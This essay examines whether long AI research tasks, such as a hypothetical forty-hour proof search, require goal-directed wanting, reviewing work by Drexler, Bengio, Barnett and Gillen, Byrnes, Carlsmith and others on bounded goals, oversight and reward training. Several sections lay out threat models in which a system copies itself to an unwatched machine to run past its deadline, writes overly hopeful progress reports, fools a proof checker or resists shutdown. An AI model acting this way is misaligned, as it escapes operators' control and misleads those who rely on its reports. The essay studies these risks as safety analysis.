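In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler describes bounded AI services that do research together. A bounded service handles one kind of request within a fixed limit on time and computing, then returns a result. In the forty-hour proof search, one service might suggest lemmas, another might spend 30 minutes trying to prove a given lemma, and another might check proofs. The service that suggests lemmas would need the conjecture as input, but none of them would need a goal that covers the whole project.

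Dividing the work among services makes the control choices easier to see, but someone or something still has to make them. When the proving service reports failure at hour 12, a mathematician could decide whether to send it a weaker lemma or switch to the counterexample search, and she would then be the one who wants an outcome. A program could decide by a fixed rule, such as switching after three failures. Or another service could be asked, "Which of these routes deserves the next four hours?" That request is as bounded as the others, but its answer determines what the whole project does next.

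It is also unclear how much thinking survives being cut up like this. People have tried it on themselves.

### Ten minutes each

In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles in relay from September to November 2018. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually need a short program. A simple one asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Nobody gave the players a method. The first player got the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. Every ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the work took over, until someone had the right answer, which the website could confirm.

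The players started 40 problems and solved four, in 48 hours of work altogether. One player alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per problem. The relay averaged 72 minutes per problem, about as much time as a single person would need, and mostly failed. But the players spread themselves thinly, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison, and practice might help, so they conclude only that relay is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced.

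The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on it in total, and the code still had a one-line bug when it reached the last player. Finding the bug required understanding both the problem and the code, and ten minutes was not enough time for that. On another problem, the final answer after 13 attempts was wrong by about one part in a hundred million.

One player later wrote that some documents ran to ten pages with no clear next step, so reading them used up the whole turn. The player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a job that anyone could do without understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Players began to label their notes so that others could skip parts, and some gave up their turns to tidy the document.

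In the relay, each player took their next question from earlier players' notes, and no one directed the work for more than ten minutes. This mildly supports the idea that direction can come from outside the thinker. But every player could read the whole problem and presumably wanted to solve it, so the experiment mainly tested what happens when a thinker keeps losing its memory. It is much weaker evidence about thinkers with no interest in the result.

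Passing on more understanding doesn't always help the next person in a chain, either. Goldhaber and Evans cite research on people who improved a tool one after another. Passing on a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because that person stopped experimenting too early.

### A million steps with the method supplied

Language models can work in much smaller pieces than people can. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, models that had to write out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks and almost never more.

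MAKER, the system Meyerson's team built, makes a separate call to a language model for every move. Each call contains the rules, a strategy that solves the puzzle, the current position and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, and the software passes that position to the next call.

The software also chooses each move by vote, collecting answers to the same question until one answer leads every other by three votes. It discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because those faults tend to accompany errors. With GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

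The voting is what makes this possible. Let p be the chance that a single answer is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong answers agree. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance that the right answer wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

The chance of a perfect run is this number raised to the power of 1,048,575. The results below are for a single-answer accuracy of 99.9%, roughly what the researchers measured for answers of normal length.

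| Lead needed to win the vote | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real voting) | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but they weren't entirely. A few moves had unusually high error rates for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

Small steps also keep the cost down. According to the researchers' formulas, if the model gets 1% of moves wrong, asking each call for 1,000 moves instead of one would cost more than 10,000 times as much. This is because two long answers almost never match exactly, so the vote hardly ever reaches a decision.

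This experiment is a good counterexample to the claim that a long task by itself requires wanting. The run has over a million steps, each depending on the one before, yet the system barely wants anything in the behavioural sense. If somebody moved a disk to the wrong peg halfway through, the later calls would keep applying the same strategy to the wrong position and probably never finish. The experiment doesn't refute Soares's argument, which concerns tasks with obstacles that nobody foresaw, because here the strategy covered every position the system would meet.

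Meyerson and colleagues distinguish "insights" (ideas and plans) from "execution" (carrying them out), and acknowledge that they tested only execution. The run required no decisions about what to attend to, whether to persist or when to stop.

### Voting on a choice of route

The voting method used by Meyerson's team needs steps for which the model often gives the right answer and no wrong answer is more common. Moving a disk meets that condition when the strategy is in the prompt, but choosing between routes to an open conjecture in the proof search may not.

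Suppose only the translation route can work, and 40% of the model's answers favour it while 60% favour the direct route. If answers are collected until one route leads by three votes, the translation route wins 23% of the time. If the required lead is ten votes, it wins less than 2% of the time. Voting strengthens whatever the model already tends to answer, which is useful for arithmetic but harmful when the model tends to favour the wrong approach.

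The researchers leave open whether some important problems can't be split into small steps, or whether finding the split might take too much computing. In research, finding the split is a large part of the work. As a first step, they had some agents propose ways to divide a task in two and others vote on the proposals, and they report promising results on multiplying large numbers. People have known how to multiply large numbers for centuries, so this is still some way from dividing up the work on a conjecture.

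### An AI that explains while people act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would help find out which scientific questions are worth asking while having no goals in the world. One part would generate theories that might explain the available data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories and giving a probability. Training would reward good explanations of a fixed body of data, so the system would never learn by changing the world and seeing what happened.

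Research with such a system would go in a cycle. People supply data, and the AI assigns probabilities to competing theories. It then suggests experiments that should reduce uncertainty about which theory is correct. People run the experiments, add the results to the data, and start again.

Suppose two theories are equally likely. Experiment A gives a positive result 90% of the time if the first theory is true and 10% of the time if the second is. For experiment B, the figures are 60% and 40%. Either result of A would raise one theory's probability to 90%, while either result of B would raise one to only 60%, so the system would rank A above B.

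In this design, people choose the subject, the AI proposes the next question, and people can reject it. But a process that prefers one experiment over another because of what it should reveal comes close to seeking an outcome, namely knowledge. Bengio and colleagues would still call the system non-agentic, and most of their argument is about how to keep this narrow preference from broadening. They worry that the system might tamper with its sources of information, so they would exclude such tampering from the experiments it may suggest. They would also use a second copy of the AI to screen out dangerous or unethical experiments.

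The builders would also have the system answer as if its answer had no effect on the world, because an AI that cared about its long-term accuracy could improve that accuracy by making the world more predictable. And the system would keep no memory from one question to the next, since an agent would store its goals and its picture of its own situation in a lasting internal state.

Bengio's team also expects hidden goals to be rare among the theories, because the system starts out favouring short ones. If a theory needs ten extra bits to include some goal-directed instructions, its starting probability falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The team thinks this needs more research, and I find it less reassuring than the other safeguards, since training only approximates the ideal weighing of theories.

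The rule about memory is hard to follow in long research. The paper notes that anyone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations back into its next question, and that its designers want to avoid this, at least when they use it as a non-agent. But a forty-hour search consists largely of such feedback, because each hour's work depends on what happened in the hour before. In the research cycle, people supply the feedback by adding new results to the data, which could work well for experiments that take a month each. A proof search that produces hundreds of intermediate facts would need either a person there all the time or software to carry the results forward, and a system with that software would look a lot like the agent the designers want to avoid.

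The newest work comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to develop AI that is safe by design. Its July 2 press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), introduces a paper by a team led by Yoshua Bengio. The paper offers a mathematical framework for an AI that makes honest predictions without goals of its own. LawZero explains in a non-technical overview that understanding, however deep, can be separated from any preference about how the world unfolds. A framework of this sort cannot show how much original research such a predictor could support.

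*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the Scientist AI method falls short for practical and theoretical reasons, and that even if it succeeded, it would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI.

### Task lists, notes and tests

Engineers who have AI systems write code for many hours already keep much of the direction outside the model. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a long job takes more than one session. A typical harness handles this roughly as follows.

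1. The harness stores a list of tasks, with a test for each one where possible.
2. A fresh session of the model reads the list and the notes from earlier sessions, and takes up one task.
3. The model changes the code, and the harness runs the tests.
4. The model writes down what it did and what should happen next. The harness then starts a new session.

This is relay programming with better handovers. The player in the relay asked for clear next steps, and testing each part might have exposed the bug that was still there at the end of the longest chain.

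A harness can store direction that it didn't supply. If a person wrote the task list, the direction came from that person. If the model wrote the list from a one-sentence request, the model made most of the control choices itself, and the saved list only preserves them for later sessions.

In search systems such as AlphaEvolve, a different part of the direction comes from outside the model. The model proposes candidates, a separate program scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for more proposals. People don't have to know the method in advance, but someone has to know how to recognise progress. This would suit the counterexample route in the proof search, if a program could measure how close each candidate came to breaking the conjecture. An unfinished proof has no such score. A system like Danus instead checks whether each claimed fact is true, but that check doesn't show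 whether the fact is useful.

The best-known figures on how much direction people still supply come from AI companies that measured their own work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), claimed that its system could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, but added that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported the same month, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene.

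The companies counted different things, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. An intervention might also be a small repair, such as restoring access to a file, that gives no direction. Still, the figures suggest that people continue to make the largest choices while models take over many of the smaller ones.

### The cost of keeping people in charge

In January 2024, Barnett and Gillen gave a reason to expect this shift. They argued that hard research requires learning things no one could have taught the system beforehand. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which estimate difficult quantities by random sampling. Somebody has to notice that such a skill is missing and decide to acquire it.

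If a person does the noticing, that person has to understand both the problem and the gaps in the AI's abilities. The AI is working on the problem and can see what it is stuck on, so it will usually notice sooner. Some skills also look pointless until one has them, as mathematics does to many students. If research has to wait for people to understand each new direction, including the dead ends, it will not go much faster than people do.

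If the AI tells the person what it needs to learn, and the person agrees to everything without understanding it, Barnett and Gillen think the AI is in effect directing itself and using the human "as a puppet". They grant that this is a little safer than having no person involved, since the person can refuse anything obviously harmful. They expect naive attempts to keep people involved to usually end this way.

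Their target is research that goes about 30 times faster than people manage, which would mean finishing a 40-hour project in 80 minutes. But if 4 of the 40 hours consist of choices that only a person can make, the project will take at least 4 hours however fast the rest becomes, so the speedup can be tenfold at most.

How often the choices come up matters too. A mathematician who picks a route every 4 hours can easily spend 15 minutes on each decision. If the system works 30 times faster, the same decisions come up every 8 minutes, and she will have to rush them, slow the system down or let it choose.

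Barnett and Gillen have no measurements for this, and they accept that a person in the loop is fine for some tasks. The objection is about speed and leaves open whether outside direction can work at all. Someone content with research that goes three times faster could keep people in charge of the main choices. I suspect many companies would not be content with that while their competitors let their systems choose.

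### Does the whole arrangement want something?

Software can direct a model without getting tired or falling behind, so it avoids most of the drawbacks of human direction. But it is open to the objection that Soares's defenders raised against asking a model one question at a time. Even if the model alone wants nothing, the model, harness and checker act together as one system, which returns to the conjecture after each setback.

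People who favour outside direction mostly accept this and reply that the want is visible. Engineers wrote the harness and understand why it works. They can read the target in the task list and many of the intermediate aims in the model's chain of thought, and can change the target by editing a file. Meyerson and colleagues add that giving each model call a tiny role makes it easier to isolate the calls, audit them and prevent collusion between them.

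I think this is a good answer where the direction comes from the harness. A fairly simple way to check is to replace the conjecture in the task file with a different one at hour 20. If the system takes up the new conjecture as readily as the old one, the harness was probably supplying the direction. If it keeps drifting back to the old conjecture, some of the wanting is in the model. Passing this test would show less about cases where the system had a reason to resist the change.

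A want that people can read may also go unread. In the relay, later players could read the code containing the one-line bug, but none of them fixed it. Nobody is likely to read a million separate calls, and a model's written reasoning may leave out or soften what matters most.

Designers also face pressure to give the software more control, because when a harness gets stuck, the easiest fix is often to let it handle that kind of obstacle by itself. After enough of these fixes, a system could become very good at getting around obstacles, including people, even if no one trained a model to have goals. Some people who discuss these systems expect designers to avoid this, because they think many designs would work well and stay under control. Both views rest on guesses about what engineers will do.

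The reply is weakest if builders later train the model on the results of whole runs. The harness would have supplied the direction at first, but training could gradually put it into the model, where nobody can change it by editing a file.

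## Can a goal stay limited to one task or to thinking alone?

Suppose the model does end up directing its own search. Training has given it a drive to settle whatever conjecture it receives, and throughout the forty-hour search it picks thoughts by how much they help settle it. So far, its wants concern only its own thinking. Some reasons to expect them to extend beyond that come from the drive itself, and others come from the training that produced it.

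### Thinking has means in the world

A system whose only goal is to settle a mathematical conjecture can still have a reason to copy itself to an unwatched machine. Suppose its operator will stop the proof search at hour 40, and the system gives itself a 20% chance of success by then and a 35% chance if it can run until hour 60. The extra 20 hours would raise its chance by 15 percentage points. If asking the operator for them works half the time, asking adds 7.5 points on average. If copying itself works 80% of the time, copying adds 12 points.

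An agent might not act on that reason if it didn't know about the second machine or wanted something else more, but wanting knowledge gives it no reason to prefer the honest way of getting more time.

Whether a want for knowledge stays limited also depends on the kind of knowledge. A want to know whether one conjecture holds can be satisfied, but a want to understand things in general always leaves more to find out. Barnett and Gillen imagine an AI assigned to cure cancer. Its training rewarded gathering information and making correct predictions, which left it with a drive to understand its surroundings. If it escaped human control, it might build massive instruments to study particular wavelengths of starlight. Soares's calculating researcher, who is curious only when it is useful, would have no reason to build them.

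### When a subgoal becomes an end

Training on results does not fully separate a goal from the things that helped to reach it. In Barnett and Gillen's example, an AI learning to run a factory does better when it has influence over the employees, so it may come to value power over people a little for its own sake. They expect such values to stay weak, because a strong one would sometimes have hurt the AI's results in training.

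A small leftover preference can still matter once it becomes easy to satisfy. Suppose a proof-writing system values a settled conjecture at 1 and each computer it controls at 0.01. In training it never had more than three computers, so the preference added at most 0.03 and nobody noticed. Given a way to control 1,000 computers, the system would value them at 10, ten times the value of the conjecture.

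Barnett and Gillen describe what training could plausibly produce, but they don't measure how often it does. The result depends a good deal on what the system did in training. If the harness always supplied one fixed machine, getting more computers never helped the system prove anything, so training didn't strengthen a habit of acquiring them.

### Asking what the task is for

Reasoning might also lead a system beyond its task. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Herd (2025) imagines an AI agent built on a language model that is about as capable as a focused person and starts out well behaved. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) To evaluate a product, the agent sorts customer reviews into genuine and fake ones, then into useful and useless ones. After each piece of work, it asks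 why it was doing that, and the answer is the larger task the work served. Eventually it arrives at the user's request.

Usually the system would then hand over the results. But the habit that took it this far could also lead it to ask what the request is for. It would find no clear answer, because its top-level goals are implicit in its training and nobody has written them down in a form it can look up.

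Herd doesn't claim to know what the system would conclude. It might decide that its goal is to follow instructions, which would be harmless. It might decide that it can supply its own goals without people, or that preventing harm means forcing people to be safe. It might also notice that it may never achieve a goal it allows to change, and so pursue its current assignment without limit. In the forty-hour search, that last conclusion would turn a goal limited to the task into an open-ended one.

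Training on long tasks penalizes an agent for wandering off, but Herd thinks this gives only weak protection. Once the agent rarely wanders in training, training stops correcting it, so it learns barely enough resistance for the situations it met there. Developers also want agents that question their subgoals and think about what a user meant. To keep such an agent on task, they would have to build a good general reasoner that avoids reasoning about itself.

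Herd had found no experiment that tested this directly by September 2025, and the supporting cases are anecdotes, such as long conversations in which GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and to want to survive. It is also unclear why a request should need a further purpose. A mathematician may wonder why anyone cares about a conjecture and still go on proving it. Herd replies that people's values rest partly on brain mechanisms, such as those behind empathy, which keep working whatever people conclude. Language models lack these mechanisms, so an argument might sway them more. But a model's trained habits may also be hard to argue away, and nobody has compared them with the human mechanisms.

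An AI's goal can expand beyond its original task without any reflection. Barnett and Gillen describe a puzzle-solving AI that takes its goal from the puzzle's description. On a longer run, it comes across other text that resembles a puzzle description and takes a new goal from it. The notes from a proof search would contain many statements that look like problems to solve.

### Why a deadline is not enough

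The case for limits starts from an older proposal in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016), which describes an AI that carries out short-term goals set by its users and does no long-term planning of its own. It should be able to paint all cars pink without going on to fill the future with pink cars. *Task-directed AGI*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, adds that such an AI could ask its user questions before and during the work.

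Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by acting in a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. This is harder to arrange than it sounds. Suppose an enchanted broomstick must fill a cauldron before 1 pm, scoring 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and 0 otherwise. The broomstick has one place to work, a deadline and a highest possible score.

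The broomstick still floods the workshop. It can never be certain that the cauldron is full, because its cameras might be faulty. If it is 99% sure, another bucket might make it 99.9% sure, which would raise its expected score from 0.99 to 0.999. However many buckets it has added, one more could raise the score again. A system that maximised its certainty about a proof would behave the same way. If the checker accepted the proof at hour 31, the system would recheck it for nine hours and look for more machines to recheck it on.

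Arbital proposes that the broomstick accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron, so that it can carry out one such plan and stop. This rule still allows the broomstick to flood the workshop if that plan also meets the 95% threshold, and it doesn't limit what happens after 1 pm. The system's components need limits too, because one that improved memory use as far as possible would bring the problem back. Arbital's *Limited AGI* generalises this by requiring the AI to want only a bounded amount at every level of its internal organisation.

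The 95% rule also works badly for research. Nobody has a plan that is 95% likely to settle an open conjecture. A system whose best plan had a 20% chance of success would never find one it could accept, and the rule does not determine what it should do instead. The system might keep looking for a better plan for as long as it could.

A research task therefore needs another definition of "finished", such as "work on the conjecture for 40 hours on this computer, then report where it stands". The system can almost certainly do that, and a report that the question is still open completes the task as fully as a proof would. But a system that cared only about handing in a report could write one at hour 1. The system therefore also has to want progress during the 40 hours, and this second want is the one that might spread beyond the task.

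Barnett and Gillen accept that an agent could want to solve one problem and then want nothing more, but they doubt that trainers could produce such an agent on purpose. They expect a trained system's goal to have many components, and they think it unlikely that all of them would stop motivating the system once it had achieved one bounded result. Work on the scale they have in mind also needs a fairly ambitious system, so trainers would have to hit a narrow range where the system is ambitious enough for hard research but still safely bounded.

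### Wants that compete

A system with one unbounded want may still behave well if its other wants are strong enough. Byrnes describes such a design in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*. ("Corrigibility" means that a system lets people shut it down or change its goals.) His example is an AI that wants paperclips. It scores each plan on how well the plan fits the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and how well it fits "the humans will remain in control", then combines the scores to choose a plan.

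The word "remain" is important because it covers what happens during the plan as well as how it ends. An AI could satisfy "the humans will ultimately wind up in control" by taking over now and handing power back much later.

The forty-hour search might compare two plans, scored here with invented numbers. Continuing in secret on a second machine scores 0.9 for settling the conjecture and 0.1 for leaving people in control. Stopping at hour 40 with a report scores 0.3 and 1.0. If the system weights the two wants equally, the secret plan averages 0.5 and the report 0.65, so the system stops. If control gets a weight of only 0.3 and settling the conjecture gets 0.7, the secret plan wins, 0.66 to 0.51. The plans tie when control has a weight of 0.4.

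Byrnes answers two objections. The first is that the AI might alter itself to stop wanting human control. He replies that the AI would reject a plan to do so because the plan would score very badly on human control, though he admits the AI might still make such a change by accident. The second objection is that an AI with both wants will make fewer paperclips than one that wants only paperclips. He agrees, but points out that people also care about more than future results and still invented rocket engines. He leaves open what happens in strange situations where the idea of "control" breaks down.

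A reader of the post raised another problem. If the AI most prefers that nobody presses its off switch, and next prefers that someone presses it and the AI shuts down, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch. Byrnes proposed scoring whole courses of events, so that one in which the AI manipulates people scores badly. This relies heavily on the part that does the scoring.

Barnett and Gillen also expect capable systems to have restraints, but they worry that training may not build those restraints into the systems' goals. Suppose trainers want an AI to make money legally, and they punish it when it steals from bank accounts. It might learn to want legal profit, or it might learn to want profit and, separately, to block actions that look like stealing. Both versions would behave identically in training, but the second may later pay someone else to steal. Because habits for getting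 past obstacles are general, they may also get a system past its trained inhibitions.

Training might also give an AI a false belief instead of a restraint. If trainers punish an AI for fooling a solution checker, it may come to believe that fooling the checker doesn't work. In the proof search, it might discover at hour 35 that the checker accepts a certain kind of faulty lemma. It would then drop the belief, and nothing else would stop it from fooling the checker.

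Byrnes's design is somewhat safer than a separate block, because the system uses its second want, that people stay in control, when it compares plans. A workaround that takes control away from people gets a low score even if nobody foresaw it, while a block stops only the actions it recognises. But the system still has to recognise that a plan takes control away from people.

### Must the limits be exactly right?

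Limiting a system's goals would not help much if every want had to be perfect. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI with many preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always gain a little from more matter and energy. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong goals lead to disaster if a powerful system pursues them over the long term as hard as it can. But he denies that one open-ended preference is enough to make a system try to take over, because its other wants may outweigh that preference unless taking over is so easy that the system gives up nothing by doing it.

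Whether the system acts on its leftover want for computers depends on how many it could get. Suppose it values each machine at 0.01 and breaking its operators' rules at −0.5. It would refuse to break the rules for five machines, a gain of 0.05, but the same flaw would lead it to break them for 1,000, a gain of 10. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to restrict an AI's options as well as shape its motives.

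Carlsmith also relies on motives that concern actions. An agent with such a motive might refuse to tell a lie even if refusing leads it to tell five lies later. Similarly, an AI could check whether each action follows its instructions. It would then accept a shutdown at hour 38 if instructed to, even though it could follow no more instructions afterward. It could still pursue a result very persistently when told to. Different copies would pursue different results, and none would care about its result apart from the instruction. People will want AI that works toward results over years, he says, but there is less commercial demand for AI that does so indefinitely.

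He thinks small errors do less damage to motives of this kind. Recognising a cat in an unusual photograph is easier than producing the most catlike image possible, because a slightly wrong idea of a cat still gives the right answer for most photographs. Rejecting forbidden actions is more like recognising cats. A system with a slightly odd idea of what "within the task" means would probably still class copying itself to another machine as outside the task.

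The comparison is encouraging, but a photograph does not search for a way to be misclassified, whereas a system looking for a proof may search through actions until it finds one that it wrongly counts as allowed by the task. Carlsmith takes this seriously, since a system that may not lie may find a technically honest way to gain power. He also warns that a restraint can be given too much weight as well as too little. With the scores above, a system that gave control a weight of 0.97 would do nothing, which scores 0 and 1.0, rather than follow a good plan that scores 0.9 and 0.96. He is optimistic mainly about systems of intermediate ability, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on systems smarter than people to hold back in this way.

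### Hour 40 with the proof unfinished

Suppose that at hour 39 the direct route lacks one lemma, and the system estimates a 50% chance of proving it within ten more hours. The table shows what the system would have reason to do under three versions of the goal, if it has no other wants and can affect the run.

| What the system wants | If the checker accepts a proof at hour 31 | At hour 39, without a proof | At hour 40, without a proof |
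|---|---|---|---|
| To be as sure as possible of the answer, with no time limit | Rechecks for as long as it can | Looks for ways to keep running | Continues if it has any means |
| To be as sure as possible of the answer by hour 40 | Rechecks until hour 40 | Looks for more machines at once | Stops |
| To make what progress it can in 40 hours on one computer, then report | Submits the proof and stops | Writes up its results and the missing lemma | Hands over the report and stops |

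Under the open-ended goal, hour 40 is an obstacle that the system can anticipate. It may start preparing at hour 30, for example by making its progress reports more hopeful than the evidence justifies. If the operator refuses an extension, the system still has other ways to continue.

With the limited goal, the system honestly reports that one lemma is missing and that ten more hours would give it an even chance of proving it. The system may recommend the extension because that is useful information, but it gains nothing if the operator agrees. The operator decides whether the lemma is worth ten hours.

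The deadline in the second row removes any reason to act after hour 40 and strengthens the reason to act just before it. So an end point decides when the system stops, but the means it uses depend on whether the goal limits them. The system can stop contentedly without a proof only if an honest failure counts as finishing the task. It will stop after succeeding only if it gains nothing from extra certainty.

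Leftover wants and other restraints can change the behavior described in any row. A system with the limited goal but a strong leftover want for computers might behave like the system in the first row, and a system with the open-ended goal but a heavily weighted want to leave people in control might stop on time. In each case, the behavior depends on how much the system could gain by exceeding its task and how much weight its other wants have against that gain.

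None of these features depends on how good the system is at mathematics. A strong drive to settle the conjecture within the 40 hours is compatible with every row of the table. The operator might not learn much from watching the run end, because a system that can't continue past hour 40 will stop whichever goal it has.

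## What does training on results change in a model's reasoning?

A language model can learn to direct its own thinking from rewards that come only after it has finished. Developers of reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, give the model problems with known answers, let it try each one several times and reward the attempts that end correctly, without grading the steps. Models trained this way learn to check their work, abandon dead ends and set subgoals, which are many of the same choices that the forty-hour proof search requires.

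### How a reward for the answer reaches the steps

After each batch of attempts, training makes every token in a better-than-average attempt slightly more likely and every token in a worse-than-average one slightly less likely. Every step in an attempt gets the same credit, so a single attempt gives almost no information about which steps helped. Over many attempts, though, helpful steps tend to appear more often in the better ones, so they gradually become more likely.

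In an invented example, a model makes 100 attempts and earns 1 for each right answer. It checks its arithmetic in 20 attempts, and 10 of those succeed. It doesn't check in the other 80, and 20 of those succeed. Measured against the average reward of 0.3, each success counts as +0.7 and each failure as −0.3. The attempts with a check total 10 × 0.7 − 10 × 0.3 = +4, and those without total 20 × 0.7 − 60 × 0.3 = −4. The model therefore learns to check more often, although the reward depended only on the answers. A verbal tic that appeared equally often in successful and failed attempts would have a total near zero.

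When the model later works on a new conjecture, it may check a lemma at hour 12 simply because training made checking likely in similar situations. Training already accounted for the later effects of checking by comparing attempts that checked with attempts that didn't.

If the model in this example had never checked anything in its 100 attempts, the reward would have had no checking to strengthen.

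### Which habits the reward can strengthen

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied this limit with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning. Both did poorly at first, but by the end Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

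Before this training, Qwen was more likely than Llama to check results, backtrack, set subgoals and work backwards from the target. So the researchers had a stronger model write Countdown solutions using these habits, and trained Llama on them briefly before the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched Qwen, even when all the example solutions ended in wrong answers. When the examples contained an empty chain of thought, or one padded with placeholder tokens to the same length, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35%, so extra length alone did not help.

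This is good evidence that the reward mostly selects among habits a model already has, at least in small models playing an arithmetic game. A further experiment replaced the Countdown solutions with 8.3 million tokens of general mathematical text rich in the four habits. Llama trained on this text again caught up with Qwen, while a version trained on text without the habits improved little.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) separated ability from control more directly, using a three-stage method that combined pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and a reasoning model that developers made by training the base model further.

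1. The researchers sorted sentences from the reasoning model's working into 5 to 15 categories, according to the patterns of activity inside the model. Such a category might be checking a result or changing approach.
2. For each category, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity. Adding activity in that direction pushes the base model toward that kind of sentence.
3. The base model then solved problems. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's internal state determined the category, and the software applied the matching push to the base model.

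In the resulting hybrid, the base model writes the text and the reasoning model decides what to do and when. For three reasoning models that share the base model Qwen2.5-32B, the table shows the percentage of MATH500 competition problems solved.

| Reasoning model | How developers trained it | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reward for right answers | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
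| R1-Distill | Imitating another model's reasoning | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ | Imitation, then reward | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Across three sets of mathematics problems and several model sizes, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reward alone and 11% for those trained by imitation. In the reward-trained pairs, the software intervened on only about 5 to 12% of tokens. When the researchers picked the categories at random in two of these pairs, recovery fell from about 77% to 20–28%. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has.

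The average doesn't show how much the results varied with model size, though. On MATH500, the hybrids recovered 95% and 83% of the gap for the two smallest reward-trained models, but only 50% and 60% for the two largest. So the account may leave out much of what reward adds to a stronger model. The QwQ result also matters for models trained in both ways, because QwQ resembled the imitators despite its later training on reward. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their categories lean toward mathematics, and that the low figures for imitation might partly reflect a weakness in their method of finding the directions.

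In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest that even imitation may mostly activate reasoning skills that a model has already learned from its original training text. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model, which took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 8 problems out of 30 to 15. Only 53.6% of the example solutions were correct, which fits the Countdown result.

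Venhoff and colleagues didn't test s1, so the two findings may be compatible. Training on s1's thousand examples probably changes a model's abilities less than training on the 800,000 used for the R1-Distill models.

### Moving some of the control outside

Muennighoff and colleagues also took away their model's control over when to stop thinking. If the model thinks for too long, software inserts the marker that ends its thinking, and the model has to answer. If it tries to stop too early, the software blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to finish. After "Wait", it recounts and finds three.

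Blocking the model's attempts to stop raised its AIME score from 50% to 57%, or from 15 problems to 17. The gains flattened out after about six blocked attempts, and blocking too often could send the model into repetitive loops. With two added "Wait"s, its MATH500 score stayed at 93%. The AIME gain is small, but the experiment shows how a decision can be split, with the software determining that the model should continue and the model determining what to re-examine.

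The model managed its token budget poorly. It couldn't count tokens reliably, even after being trained to. When asked to use more steps, it wrote shorter ones, so the total length hardly changed. Muennighoff and colleagues describe this as the model hacking its way around the limit. A model would behave the same way if it wrote as much as such problems usually take and then divided the text into the requested number of steps, so this behavior isn't clear evidence of a wish to keep thinking.

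In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get the benefits of reinforcement learning without further training, by changing only how software picks text from a model. Their method raises each answer's probability to the fourth power, which strongly favours answers the model gives a high probability.

Sharpening a model's probabilities, here by raising them to the fourth power and rescaling them, can have different effects when applied to whole answers than when applied one token at a time. Suppose a model can begin an answer in two ways. Opening A leads to one complete answer with a probability of 40%, and opening B leads to two with 30% each, so the model normally starts with B 60% of the time. Sharpening only the first choice compares 0.4⁴ with 0.6⁴, and A's chance drops to 16%. Sharpening whole answers compares 0.4⁴ with 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, and A's chance rises to 61%, because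 this method accounts for the complete answers each opening leads to. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws the same distinction.

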